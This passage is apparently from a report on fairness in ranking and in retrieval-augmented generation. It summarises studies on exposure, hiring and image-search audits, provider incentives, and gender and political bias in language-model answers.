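Group labels are often the hardest data to get. Jänich shows that an auditor can estimate each group's share of the results without labelling every document. The method learns from 500 labelled examples per group and a further labelled sample of 10,000 documents, and corrects for its classifier's typical errors. For gender, the average error in a fairness measure was 0.037, compared with 0.068 from counting the classifier's predicted labels. The method helps monitor a repair, but group-based retrieval still needs a label for each document.

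A platform needs both a repair and a constraint when its scores are wrong and attention is scarce. Suppose the gig-work platform corrects the red workers' scores from 0.72 to their true value of 0.90. All four workers now have the same score, but the platform still has to vary their order to divide attention equally. A platform may also need a temporary constraint while a slow repair, such as building up the collection, takes effect.

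In *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020) combine the two in a system that learns relevance from clicks with an unbiased estimator and keeps adjusting the ranking so that groups receive fair exposure over time. The exposure constraint can improve the relevance estimates. If it moves the lower item in the click example to a place that people see half the time, the typical error in the item's corrected rate falls from 15 points to about 9. Better estimates in turn make any exposure target that depends on relevance more accurate.

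## What re-ranking changes for the people being ranked

Most tests of fair ranking use simulations or stored data, which cannot show whether a new order helps the people being ranked. Re-ranking helps them only if the live ranking changes and searchers then choose differently. There is little evidence on either point, and none of the studies below tracks whether candidates get real jobs.

### LinkedIn's live test

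Geyik and colleagues describe LinkedIn's system as the first large-scale deployment of fair ranking in hiring. They tested it for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters. Half of them, chosen at random, saw results from Det-Greedy, which keeps each gender's share of the list close to its share of the candidates who match the search. The other half saw the usual ranking, which came from a model trained to predict successful hires.

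| Measure | Usual ranking | Fair ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worst-off gender, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages that recruiters sent | – | within 1% of the usual ranking |
| Messages that got a positive reply | – | within 1% of the usual ranking |

A search counts as representative if every prefix of its list contains at least the minimum number of candidates of each gender. Skew is the natural logarithm of a group's share of the list divided by its target share, so a skew of 0 means the group is exactly on target. A skew of −0.259 means the group has about 77 percent of its target share, for example 31 percent of the places instead of 40. With a skew of −0.011, the same group would have 39.6 percent.

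LinkedIn then extended the fair ranking to all its recruiters worldwide. A constraint can therefore change real rankings on a large scale, apparently without harming recruiters.

The benefit to candidates is less clear. The published figures don't separate messages to women from messages to men. Suppose the recruiters in each half sent 1,000 messages. Women could have received 300 in both halves, or 300 in one and 400 in the other, and the totals would be the same. Geyik and colleagues don't report hires either.

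As with any target based on a qualified pool, a list can count as representative under LinkedIn's target even if the recruiter's filters unfairly exclude women.

### Image search after the audits

Outsiders have audited image results for longer, because anyone can run an image search and count the faces. *Who's a CEO?* (Langston, 2015) reported on a University of Washington study of 45 occupations. Women made up 11 percent of the top 100 Google images for "CEO" but 27 percent of US chief executives. The images significantly underrepresented women for only a few of the jobs. One of the worst was "author", for which *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) reports that women made up 25 percent of the images and 56 percent of US authors.

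People asked to choose the best image for an occupation tended to pick one that matched the stereotype. If searchers click the same way, an engine that learns from clicks could undo a one-off correction to its rankings.

Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) found that men were overrepresented in the results for most of the jobs it examined, and that women appeared lower than men for many jobs. Pew classified the people in the images with machine vision, which let it cover a broad sample.

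After Google and other search engines responded to the early findings, Feng and Shah (2022), in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, tested whether the correction still worked when searches were worded differently. By then, the proportion of women in results for "CEO" was in line with current statistics, but a search for "CEO United States" returned fewer women, according to the University of Washington. Adding a country to the name of a profession produced high levels of gender bias on Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex.

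Outsiders cannot see what Google changed. The image collection may have improved, because in 2014 Getty Images created a catalogue of pictures of women at work. But better pictures or better scores should have helped the longer query as well. The results look more like a correction to particular queries, and Shah suspected that the problem had "only been fixed on the surface". Feng and Shah propose three re-ranking algorithms that could apply to any query. The algorithms reduced gender bias in simulated and real image data, but these tests were not run on a live search engine.

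In 2024 Guilbeault and colleagues published a much larger study in *Nature*. According to Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias*, they analysed more than a million images and billions of words from Google, Wikipedia and IMDb, covering about 3,500 social categories such as "nurse" and "banker". They found a stronger gender bias in the images than in the text. Women were underrepresented in online images overall, the Stanford Graduate School of Business reports. Some of the material came from sites other than Google, so Google's ranking is unlikely to be the only source of the bias.

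The same team asked 450 people to look up occupations in either Google News or Google Images and then say which gender they associated with each occupation. People who had searched for images gave more gendered answers. The experiment compares pictures with text, so we can't tell from it whether re-ranking a page of pictures would weaken the association. The audits cover different jobs and count people in different ways, which makes it hard to say how much image results have improved since 2015.

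### Whether employers choose differently

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) asked 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to act as employers. The workers they chose from came from TaskRabbit, where people hire help for odd jobs.

The researchers collected three real lists of ten workers. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half. The researchers showed each worker's number of completed tasks, share of positive reviews and reliability. They replaced the workers' names with common white names so that race would not affect the choices. All ten workers in a list fitted on one page.

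Each participant saw all three lists, one for a moving job, one for event staffing and one for shopping, and picked four workers from each in order of preference. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see TaskRabbit's own order, a random order or a fair order produced by Det-Greedy. The fair order had a target of 42 percent women, their share of workers on the site, and always put the three women in second, fourth and sixth place. Some participants saw the same lists with the workers' genders swapped, so that each list had three men and seven women.

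The table shows women's share of the choices when they were the minority.

| Job | Choices counted | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | first only | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving | all four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | first only | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing | all four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | first only | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
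| Shopping | all four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The random order helps separate the effect of position from other factors. The workers and their profiles were the same in every order, so the rise from 10.3 to 22.0 percent in moving jobs comes from the women's positions on the page. That is still 8 points short of the women's 30 percent share of each list. The remaining gap reflects the women's profiles, the participants' preferences or chance.

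The swapped lists help distinguish the effect of profiles from that of participants' preferences. In the random order, women received 27.3 percent of all choices for moving jobs, while men with the same profiles received 29.7 percent when they were the minority, apparently because participants thought of moving as men's work. Women did better than men with the same profiles in the other two jobs, receiving 30.5 percent against 26.9 percent in event staffing and 31.3 percent against 28.6 percent in shopping.

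Shuffling TaskRabbit's order was enough to achieve much of the gain. The fair order raised women's share of first choices for moving by 5.7 points more than the shuffle did, but with about 180 participants in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. There is much stronger evidence that the fair order helped women more than TaskRabbit's order did.

### Where the gain shrank

The fair order raised women's share of first choices for moving jobs by 17.4 points, but their share of all four choices by only 5.2, because nearly all the gain was in the first choice. Calculated from the shares for the top one, two, three and four choices, women's share of second choices was about 26 percent under TaskRabbit's order and 24 percent under the fair one. Their share rose from about 33 to 36 percent for third choices and from 24 to 26 percent for fourth choices.

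Sühr and colleagues conclude that the fair order mostly moves women up an employer's list of preferences and adds few women to the selection. This is probably because anyone picking four people out of ten on a single page will look at most of them, whatever order they appear in. How much the gain matters depends on whether the employer hires only their first choice or interviews all four. If all four are interviewed, the fair order raises the average number of women interviewed from 0.93 to 1.14.

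The gain also depended on the workers' records. The next table averages women's share of all four choices over the three jobs.

| List of workers | TaskRabbit's order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|
| Men had completed far more tasks | 18.2% | 22.4% |
| Women had the better records overall | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Hardly anyone had completed a task | 17.7% | 24.4% |

The fair order helped most on the third list, where the women's profiles resembled the men's and TaskRabbit had put all three women at the bottom. On the first list, participants could still see the difference in experience after the women were moved up. On the second, women made up 30 percent of the list but participants already chose them far more often than that, so the fair order had little to correct.

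Preferences about gender limited the gain too. On the first list, the fair order raised women's share of the choices for moving jobs from 16.5 to 18.4 percent. When the three less experienced workers were men, it raised their share from 15.3 to 23.3 percent. The job, the profiles and the positions were the same in both cases. Sühr and colleagues treat these comparisons between lists as exploratory, because the fair order's effect did not differ significantly in some of their tests.

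In a sample of 100 longer comments, about 12 percent of participants wrote that they had tried to balance the genders. A few passed over one gender for one job and made up for it in another. Between 59 and 67 percent, depending on the job, reported that they had not considered gender.

The participants weren't hiring anyone with their own money, and the researchers deliberately chose lists where women ranked low, which left room for improvement. The effect on a real platform could also be larger, since position probably matters more in a list several pages long. Jobindex's records cover real recruiters, but nobody randomly assigned them to different rankings.

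### Why equal exposure can bring unequal benefit

Fairness rules usually treat exposure as if it were the benefit a provider receives. Patro and colleagues give numerical examples of how the two can differ.

The first involves a prejudiced employer. Two employers each see three workers, and the chance of a click is 0.6 for first place, 0.3 for second and 0.1 for third. The first employer sees a red worker followed by two blue workers, and the second sees a blue worker followed by two red ones, so each group's exposure totals 1.0. But the second employer ignores the blue worker and treats the two red workers as first and second. The red group's expected clicks are 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5, and the blue group's are 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

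The platform could compensate by moving both blue workers to the top of the first employer's list. This would bring the groups to 0.9 and 1.0, but it would change the results of the employer who had treated everyone fairly and let the other employer keep discriminating. A platform that can identify a discriminating employer may do better to address the discrimination directly.

In the second example, two news agencies publish equally good articles about the same event. First place gets 0.6 of the attention and second place 0.4. The platform puts agency A first, then swaps the articles for the next period, so each agency has a total exposure of 1.0. But by then interest in the story has halved, so agency A's benefit is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and agency B's is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The faster a story ages, the less a later turn at the top is worth. Methods that correct exposure over a series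 of searches depend on such turns, so they suit stable products better than news or job vacancies that close within days.

Attention can also pass from one item to another. In the third example, an online shop recommends five items equally often, so each gets 20 percent of the visitors. Every item's page links to two similar items, and a fifth of that page's visitors follow those links. Each page therefore loses 4 percentage points, 2 to each linked item.

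| Item | Pages that link to it | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 20% | 18% |
| b | 4 | 20% | 24% |
| c | 4 | 20% | 24% |
| d | 1 | 20% | 18% |
| e | 0 | 20% | 16% |

Items b and c end up with 50 percent more exposure than e, although the main ranking treated all five equally. Advertisements, lists of trending items and links from other sites can have the same effect. An auditor who measures only the main ranking would miss this effect.

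Early exposure is worth more than later exposure because clicks and sales feed back into an item's score. A small shop that gets no exposure at the start may close before the system gives it its share.

### Ranking for income or retention

Some researchers have started to optimise the benefit itself. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, define a provider's income as exposure multiplied by what a unit of exposure earns at that moment. Income can mean sales, orders or any other benefit the platform can measure. They aim to make each item's total income proportional to its relevance. In the news example, the two equally good articles would have to earn the same, so agency B would need more than one turn at the top.

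The DIDRF algorithm fills the list from the top. For each place, it scores every remaining item on how much the item would help the searcher there and how much placing it there would reduce the inequality in income relative to relevance. It then picks the item with the highest weighted sum of the two scores and updates the incomes before filling the next place.

Public ranking datasets do not include providers' incomes, so Li and colleagues took records of how earnings per unit of attention changed over time in real advertising campaigns and an online shop, and assigned them arbitrarily to web documents. The table shows two of their tests. Quality is measured relative to the best possible ranking, and the unfairness figures can be compared only within a test.

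| Test | Ranking | Quality | Income unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dataset, relevance known | Sorted by relevance | 100% | 24.18 |
| | Best rival on fairness | 86% | 1.34 |
| | DIDRF | 88% | 1.21 |
| Large dataset, relevance learned from clicks | Sorted by estimated relevance | 51% | 2.86 |
| | Random order | 39% | 1.73 |
| | Best rival on fairness | 42% | 1.46 |
| | DIDRF | 45% | 1.35 |

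DIDRF made incomes fairer than any rival method did, but by a small margin. In the second test, its lists were only slightly better for searchers than random ones. Li and colleagues adapted all the rival fairness methods to the income target, so the comparison doesn't measure how unfair incomes would be under a rule that only divides exposure, which a platform would want to know before switching.

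The method also assumes the platform knows how much each item gains from a unit of exposure. An online shop can estimate this from its sales, but a hiring site often can't, because it never learns who got the job.

*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) considers dating and recruitment platforms, where both sides have to agree to a match. On a large Japanese dating site, people with few matches were much more likely to leave the next month, and the first few matches made the most difference. The paper argues that most platforms ultimately want people to stay, and that equalising exposure achieves this only by luck.

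Their method, MRet, learns a curve for each user that gives the chance f of staying after m matches. Suppose the platform can show visitor x one person, and the chance that x and person y match is r. MRet picks the y with the largest total gain:

[f(x, m_x + r) − f(x, m_x)] + [f(y, m_y + r) − f(y, m_y)]

Here m_x and m_y are the matches that x and y already have. A first match may raise a newcomer's chance of staying from 50 to 70 percent, while another match for a popular member raises that member's chance from 94 to 95 percent. MRet will then often show the newcomer, even if a match with the popular member is more likely. Finding the best list of several people is NP-hard, but if each additional match raises the chance of staying by less than the one before, MRet can find an approximate solution by scoring each person separately and sorting by score.

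In a simulation with 1,000 users on each side, MRet kept more users than any other practical method, though it produced only about 70 percent as many matches as a system that maximised matches. Kishimoto and colleagues also tested the exposure controller by Morik and colleagues, described in the last section. It spread matches without regard to how many each person needed, so some users had more than enough while others left.

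The researchers then built a simulation from the dating site's data, where matches were rare. Maximising matches kept more users than the exposure controller did, and MRet again kept the most.

This result comes from a simulation that assumes matches cause people to stay, but people who use the site less may both match less and leave sooner for other reasons. Retention is also the platform's goal, and pursuing it may not be fair to users. If two people are equally suitable but one would stay for months without a match, MRet's objective favors showing the other person.

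### How providers respond

Providers can also change their behaviour once they understand a rule. Patro and colleagues describe a system that recommends one item at a time and gives all relevant items equal exposure. Providers A and B each have two items, so each item gets 25 percent of the exposure and each provider gets 50 percent. If A lists a copy of one item, each of the five items gets 20 percent, so A gets 60 percent and B gets 40 percent. If B also adds a copy, both return to 50 percent, but a third of the collection is now redundant.

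Di Nunzio, Fabris and colleagues studied how strong the incentive to duplicate items is in *Incentives for Item Duplication under Fair Ranking Policies* (2021). They simulated 100 repetitions of one query with five items whose relevance fell in equal steps. They copied each item in turn and compared a ranking that served only searchers with one that also matched each item's share of attention to its share of relevance. The copy was as relevant as the original in some runs and half as relevant in others, as might happen if the two listings had to share their reviews.

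Copying brought a larger gain under the fair ranking for every item and in every setting, because exact proportionality also gives the copy attention in proportion to its relevance. If five items have relevance 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the best one should get 1/4.5, or 22 percent, of the attention. A perfect copy raises the total for the pair to 2/5.5, or 36 percent, and even a copy with half the relevance raises it to 30 percent.

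When the system sorts by relevance, a perfect copy of the top item takes second place. Under the researchers' model of attention, this raises the total attention its provider receives from 70 to 80.5 per 100 searches, a gain of 15 percent. A copy half as relevant would come last and add almost nothing.

A fair ranking that gave more weight to searchers rewarded copying less. Ordering items at random, with more relevant items more likely to rank high, rewarded copying about as much as the strongly fair ranking did.

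Di Nunzio and colleagues did not observe real providers, and a market of five items is very small. But they cite complaints on Airbnb host and Amazon seller forums about duplicate listings, and they show a 2021 Amazon results page with near-duplicates among the top four results for "controller".

A platform can reduce the incentive to list copies by dividing exposure among providers instead of items. Provider A would then keep 50 percent no matter how many copies it listed, unless it opened a second account. Software can detect and remove exact copies, but near-copies are sometimes legitimate, for example when a seller offers a product on slightly different terms. Patro and colleagues suggest basing relevance scores partly on things that are hard to copy, such as reviews. This would put copies at a disadvantage, but also new providers, who have no reviews yet.

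Other responses are harder to classify. A restaurant may improve its food, and a video maker may give up a speciality to imitate whatever ranks well. A university that makes test scores optional, to be fair to applicants who cannot take the test, also lets applicants with low scores hide them. A rule that guarantees exposure changes the rewards for all of these choices, and a platform cannot tell from data collected before launch how providers will react.

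### What to monitor after launch

- **Outcomes by group.** Count views, contacts and, where possible, hires or sales separately for each group. Keep a random share of searches on the old ranking for comparison.
- **Reworded queries.** Add a place, a synonym or a job level to the queries that already pass.
- **Choices at the same position.** If searchers pick one group less often at the same position and with similar profiles, more exposure may not help it much.
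- **The whole page.** Include advertisements, similar items and trending lists in each provider's exposure.
- **Timing.** Check whether some providers get most of their exposure after interest has fallen or the vacancy has closed.
- **New listings and accounts.** A rise in near-copies soon after launch suggests that providers are exploiting the rule.
- **Departures.** Record which providers leave and how much exposure, income or contact they had before they left.

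## When a language model reads the search results

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component passes a few documents to a language model, which writes a single answer from them. The user sees the answer and perhaps some citations, but not the ranking. A provider gains only if its document enters the model's input, influences the answer and is visibly credited.

### Entering the input, being used and being credited

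A retrieved document is either included in the model's input or left out. *Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2024) assumes that the model gives equal attention to the top k documents and none to the rest. Suppose k is 5 and ten documents are equally useful. A fixed ranking always passes the same five to the model and never the other five. A fair rule would include each document in half of the inputs.

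It is harder to tell whether the model used a document. Kim and Diaz count a document as used if a second model judges that the answer follows from it. But *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) points out that a language model can answer from memory and then look for a document that matches. That document counts as used, although the model would have written the same answer without it. A better test would be to remove the document, ask again, and check whether the answer changes.

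Other documents influence an answer but get no credit. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compares the relevant pages that AI search systems read with the pages they cite. For three families of models, the estimated chance of at least one missing citation was 10.5, 70.3 and 99.3 percent. Each additional page read raised the expected number of uncited pages by 13 percent. A fairness rule that gives the model pages from more providers may therefore leave more of those providers uncredited.

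### Drawing the ranking at random

To give useful documents more equal chances, Kim and Diaz replaced the fixed ranking with the kind of random draw that Oosterhuis and colleagues use in training. They rescaled each retrieval score s to between 1 and 2 and made a document's chance of being drawn next proportional to

e^(s^α)

The setting α controls the randomness. At α = 1, the document with the highest score is 2.7 times as likely to come first as the one with the lowest. At α = 2 it is 20 times as likely, and at α = 8 the draw usually reproduces the fixed ranking.

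Kim and Diaz combined three retrievers with four language models and tested the twelve systems on seven personalisation tasks. For each request, they drew 100 rankings and gave the model the top five documents from each ranking. They counted a document as useful if the model did better with that document alone than with none.

Answer quality mostly held up. The paper gives detailed figures for two tasks, classifying academic papers and generating text from news articles. When the rankings were almost completely random, quality fell significantly in 21 of 24 cases. Across the four milder levels of randomness, quality was significantly better than with the fixed ranking in ten of 96 comparisons, nine of them in the text-generation task, and significantly worse in one. Kim and Diaz suggest that a fixed ranking can repeatedly give the model the same distracting document or keep out a useful one.

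Randomness did little harm here partly because useful documents were common. In the text task, 31 percent of the documents were useful, so five random picks would usually include at least one. Kim and Diaz also dropped requests with only one useful document. On the open web, where most pages are useless for any given question, the same amount of randomness would probably do more harm.

Fairer retrieval usually led to fairer attribution. But if only one or two of the five documents helped much, the model could rely on those and make attribution less equal than retrieval. The method aims for fairness between individual documents rather than groups. The draw follows the retriever's scores, so a group that the retriever scores too low still gets fewer places.

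### Exposure, usefulness and attribution by group

Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, apply the same distinctions to groups. A group's exposure is the average number of its documents in the top ten. Its utility is how much those documents improve an answer when the model reads them one at a time, and its attribution is how many of them support the final answer. They examine whether these quantities help explain why a system answers questions about some groups better than others.

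The researchers took Wikipedia articles from the TREC benchmark and grouped them by popularity, article age, topic age and first letter of the title. Two language models, Llama and Gemma, wrote articles from their titles and titles from their articles. A score out of 100 measured how closely the models' wording matched the real text.

Retrieval raised the average score but widened many gaps between groups. When Llama wrote geography articles, the gap between the best-served and worst-served popularity groups was 5.7 points without retrieval and almost 15 points with any of the three retrievers.

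Dehghan and McDonald conclude that retrieval amplifies disparities in most cases, but this fits their results for writing articles better than their results for writing titles. For geography titles, retrieval narrowed the gap in 18 of 24 comparisons. Gemma's gap between popularity groups fell from 24.8 points to between 9.6 and 13.9, depending on the retriever.

A group's exposure, utility and attribution usually either all correlated positively with its accuracy or all correlated negatively, depending on the setting. In some settings, groups with more documents in the input got better answers, and in others they got worse ones. The researchers suggest that a group the model knows little about has more room to improve, even with few documents. Each correlation is based on only four groups, too few to show which of the three matters most.

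### The model's own preferences

A model may treat two equally suitable documents differently because of where they come from. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models as agents that search the web and choose products, hotels or academic papers. They compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others, and they largely agreed on which. For instance, ten favoured Booking.com and six avoided Expedia.

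The researchers then compared pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other, counting only cases where the model chose exactly one. The typical model chose the worse item 68 percent of the time when that item came from a favoured site and the better one came from an avoided site. The rate was 2 percent when the sites were reversed and 19 percent when both sites were neutral.

The site's name probably doesn't account for all of that difference. Song and colleagues identified the favoured sites from the same runs, and items on those sites may have had advantages that the list of requirements missed. But in a separate test that changed only each item's source, every model chose the same text more often under a favoured site's name. Equal places in the input would therefore not give Expedia equal bookings, just as equal exposure does not help workers whom a prejudiced employer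 ignores.

A document's language has a similar effect. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that models were more likely to cite documents correctly when they were in English, even when all the documents were relevant. A document's position in the input could strengthen this effect.

### Why balanced documents may not give balanced answers

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combine the effects of the documents and the model in one formula:

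output bias = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + L

Here E₁ is the average lean of the documents in first place, from −1 if they all favour one side to 1 if they all favour the other. The weight w₁ measures how strongly the model responds to a document in that place, and L is roughly the model's lean without any documents. The researchers estimated the weights by changing the mix of documents at each position and recording the answers. Llama depended most on the first documents, while Qwen spread its political weights more evenly. The formula predicted most new mixes well, but it did poorly for Gemma on gender with five documents.

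The table shows the leans for two of the four models tested. Every question had two equally acceptable answers. Negative numbers mean a liberal lean in the political column and a male lean in the gender column.

| Component | Political lean | Gender lean |
|---|---|---|
| Document collection | 0 | −0.49 |
| Retriever's top result | −0.12 | −0.80 |
| Llama without documents | −0.72 | −0.07 |
| Llama with one document | −0.30 | −0.80 |
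| Llama with five documents | −0.25 | −0.66 |
| Mistral without documents | −0.23 | 0 |
| Mistral with one document | −0.32 | −0.78 |

Retrieval reduced Llama's political lean because the documents were more balanced than the model. But retrieval gave the same model a strong male lean on gender questions, because about three quarters of the biographies in the collection were of men and the retriever favoured men even more.

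Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing documents may not fully correct a model's own lean. Their formula implies that it can if the lean is smaller than the total effect the documents can have. Suppose a model reads one document with a weight of 0.6 and has a lean of −0.3. An even mix of documents leaves the output at −0.3. To bring it to zero, the documents' average lean must be 0.5, so three quarters of them must come from the other side, which balances the answers but leaves the providers with unequal exposure.

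### Forcing gender balance at retrieval

In *Towards FairRAG*, Tikoo (2026) tested the effect of balancing the documents by gender. GPT-4o-mini had to name notable people in a field and cite a Wikipedia article for each. Half of the articles in the collection were about women. For each question, the system took 50 candidate articles and passed five to the model.

The experiment compared four rankers over 80 trials each. The first sorted by relevance, and the second used Kim and Diaz's random draw. A third, the forced ranker, reserved about half of the five places for each gender. The fourth adjusted the random draw at each step to bring women's position-weighted exposure to 50 percent.

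| Ranker | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of citations | People correctly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by relevance | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Random draw | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced balance | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Random draw, adjusted for gender | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

The random draw did not increase women's exposure as a group, because it used the same scores. Forced balance more than doubled their share of exposure without reducing correct citations, but the share remained below half. One explanation is their position in the ranking. If two women are in the last two of five places, the logarithmic formula gives them 28 percent of the exposure. A model that reads all five documents equally would give them 40 percent, so the measured gap depends partly on a formula designed for human readers.

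The adjusted draw reached equal exposure but reduced correct citations by 25.5 percentage points. Tikoo attributes this to less relevant documents entering the top five. That is plausible, but the measure counts how many of the people named have a correct citation to the model's documents, not how much relevance the system lost. Women also received 63 percent of the citations, so balancing the input overcorrected the output.

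### Opposite disparities that cancel out

A system can favour men on one topic and women on another and still look fair on average. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* examines this with multiple-choice questions that name one man and one woman who are both correct answers, so the right reply is "both". The gap for a topic is the share of replies that name only the man minus the share that name only the woman.

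The retriever finds 30 documents, a reranker selects five, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answers the question. The table shows the nine topics in RoMQA, a dataset of questions with several correct answers. The first two columns show how often each person's own article was among the top five documents before the researchers changed the reranker.

| Topic | Man's article in top five | Woman's article in top five | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
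|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors and filmmakers | 91.2% | 92.9% | +2.11 | +1.65 |
| Computer science | 93.1% | 95.3% | −0.72 | +0.43 |
| Former countries | 94.1% | 94.8% | −1.21 | +0.41 |
| Human rights | 95.7% | 97.9% | −3.56 | +1.04 |
| Literature | 93.3% | 93.7% | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Medicine | 85.0% | 87.8% | +0.46 | +0.58 |
| Netherlands | 94.2% | 95.2% | +1.94 | −0.51 |
| Sociology | 93.6% | 96.1% | −0.92 | −0.19 |
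| Southeast Asia | 90.6% | 88.7% | −4.09 | −2.55 |
| Average size of gap | | | 1.69 | 0.83 |

The paper's main illustration of cancelling covers only five of these topics: actors and filmmakers, human rights, literature, the Netherlands and sociology. Their gaps average −0.04 points, which looks neutral, but their average size, ignoring direction, is 1.75. Over all nine topics, the gaps average −0.64, so cancelling hides much of the disparity. It hides much less in the second dataset, from TREC, where six of the nine topics favour men. The gaps in that dataset average +1.22, and their average size is 1.56.

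Women's articles reached the top five more often on eight of the nine RoMQA topics, yet the system favoured men on four of those eight. The reverse happened on Southeast Asia. The researchers conclude that the language model adds a disparity of its own. The other documents in the top five may also contribute, since a candidate's own article is only one of the five.

### Tuning the reranker on the model's replies

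To correct the gaps, the researchers trained a separate copy of the reranker for each topic:

1. Measure which gender the system favours on the topic.
2. Give the language model each retrieved document on its own, and sample five replies.
3. Pair documents for the same question, preferring the one that more often leads the model to name the candidate of the disfavoured gender.
4. Train the reranker to give the preferred document a higher score.

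On actors and filmmakers, for example, where the system favours men, one document might lead the model to name the woman in four of five replies and another to name the man in all five. The reranker learns to prefer the first document. For each pair, the training loss is

−log σ(s₁ − s₂) + (λ/2) × [(s₁ − r₁)² + (s₂ − r₂)²]

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the preferred and the other document, r₁ and r₂ are their scores before training, and σ converts the difference into a probability. The second term keeps the scores close to their old values. The researchers chose λ and the training speed for each topic to minimise the gap in a validation sample, while allowing accuracy there to fall by at most half a point.

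The average size of the gap across all nine topics fell by 51 percent on RoMQA and by 40 percent on the TREC data, with accuracy almost unchanged. On RoMQA, almost a third of the improvement comes from the human rights topic, which has only 15 of the 961 questions. Weighting the topics by number of questions still gives a reduction of 48 percent.

The researchers chose the nine topics from 50, keeping those with enough people of each gender, enough questions and a gap that pointed the same way in two samples, so they are not a random selection. The initial gaps were also small, averaging under two percentage points.

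Simpler corrections did worse. A single reranker for all topics left the average gap on RoMQA at 1.75 points. Balancing the top five documents by gender increased the gap to 1.93, perhaps because the swapped documents were mostly about people other than the two candidates. On the TREC data, the same balancing reduced the gap from 1.56 to 1.12.

### Whether correcting the reranker is enough

The paper argues that correcting the reranker alone is enough. Language models are expensive to retrain, and one model usually serves many purposes. A fairness objective could make the retriever miss relevant documents, while a reranker only reorders what the retriever has found. The paper also cites a 2019 result by Dwork and Ilvento that components that are each fair alone can form an unfair system, so it makes sense to measure the final answers and adjust one component until they are balanced.

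The experiment supports part of this argument. For the Netherlands, women's articles were already easier to find, but the replies favoured men by 1.9 points. Changing only the reranker shifted this to 0.5 points in women's favour. A reranker can thus offset a disparity that arises in the language model, as Zhao and colleagues' formula would predict.

The offset is incomplete, though, and it depends on the model. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all nine RoMQA topics favoured women, so nothing cancelled out, and tuning reduced the average gap only from 3.0 to 2.0 points. On computer science, the gap fell only from 5.1 to 4.9 points because any larger correction reduced accuracy too much. The topic of actors and filmmakers favoured men with the small model and women with the large one. A reranker tuned for the small model would probably widen the large model's gap on that topic.

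The reranker also needs suitable documents in the pool. Medicine was the only RoMQA topic where the gap moved in the wrong direction. Many of its questions were about details that biographies rarely mention, such as causes of death. As a result, few documents led the model to name either candidate.

A reranker cannot recover a document that the retriever did not find. The experiment barely tests this case, because every question named both candidates, so the retriever could search for their names. An ordinary question such as "Who shaped this field?" names nobody. If the retriever misses a woman's article, she can appear in the answer only if another document mentions her or the model learned about her in training. This problem has to be fixed before reranking, for example by adding text to the index.

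### Bias from clean documents

In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) found that retrieval can make a model's answers less fair even after every biased document has been removed. They tested two Llama and two GPT-4o models while varying the share of biased documents in the collection. A share of 20 percent was enough to produce biased answers, and bias generally grew with the share. Even with no biased documents, all four models became less fair when they predicted the reading scores of US students. The GPT models also became less fair on a set of questions about stereotypes, in categories including age, gender and socioeconomic status.

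Hu and colleagues suggest that the documents made the models more confident. The models gave fewer replies such as "I do not know" and more definite answers, some of which were biased. Zhao and colleagues' results show a similar change, although their gender documents were skewed towards men. Without documents, Mistral refused every gender question, so its measured lean was zero. With one document, it refused less than 1 percent of them and strongly favoured men. Both studies count a refusal as unbiased, so part of the increase in measured bias may be a lean that refusals had hidden.

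Hu and colleagues also tried an ordinary reranker, which made little difference, and a summariser, which reduced bias the most. The reranker result is only weak evidence against tuning a reranker for fairness, because theirs sorted by relevance and every document in the test was biased, so there were no unbiased documents to rank higher.

It is still unclear whether a tuned reranker would help with clean documents. In the topic-level experiment the correct answer was always "both", so the model never had to decline to answer. A reranker that always gives the model five documents can change which way those documents lean, but the model may become more willing to answer when it shouldn't. The system may also need the option to give the model no documents, or to instruct it to say when the documents do not settle the question.
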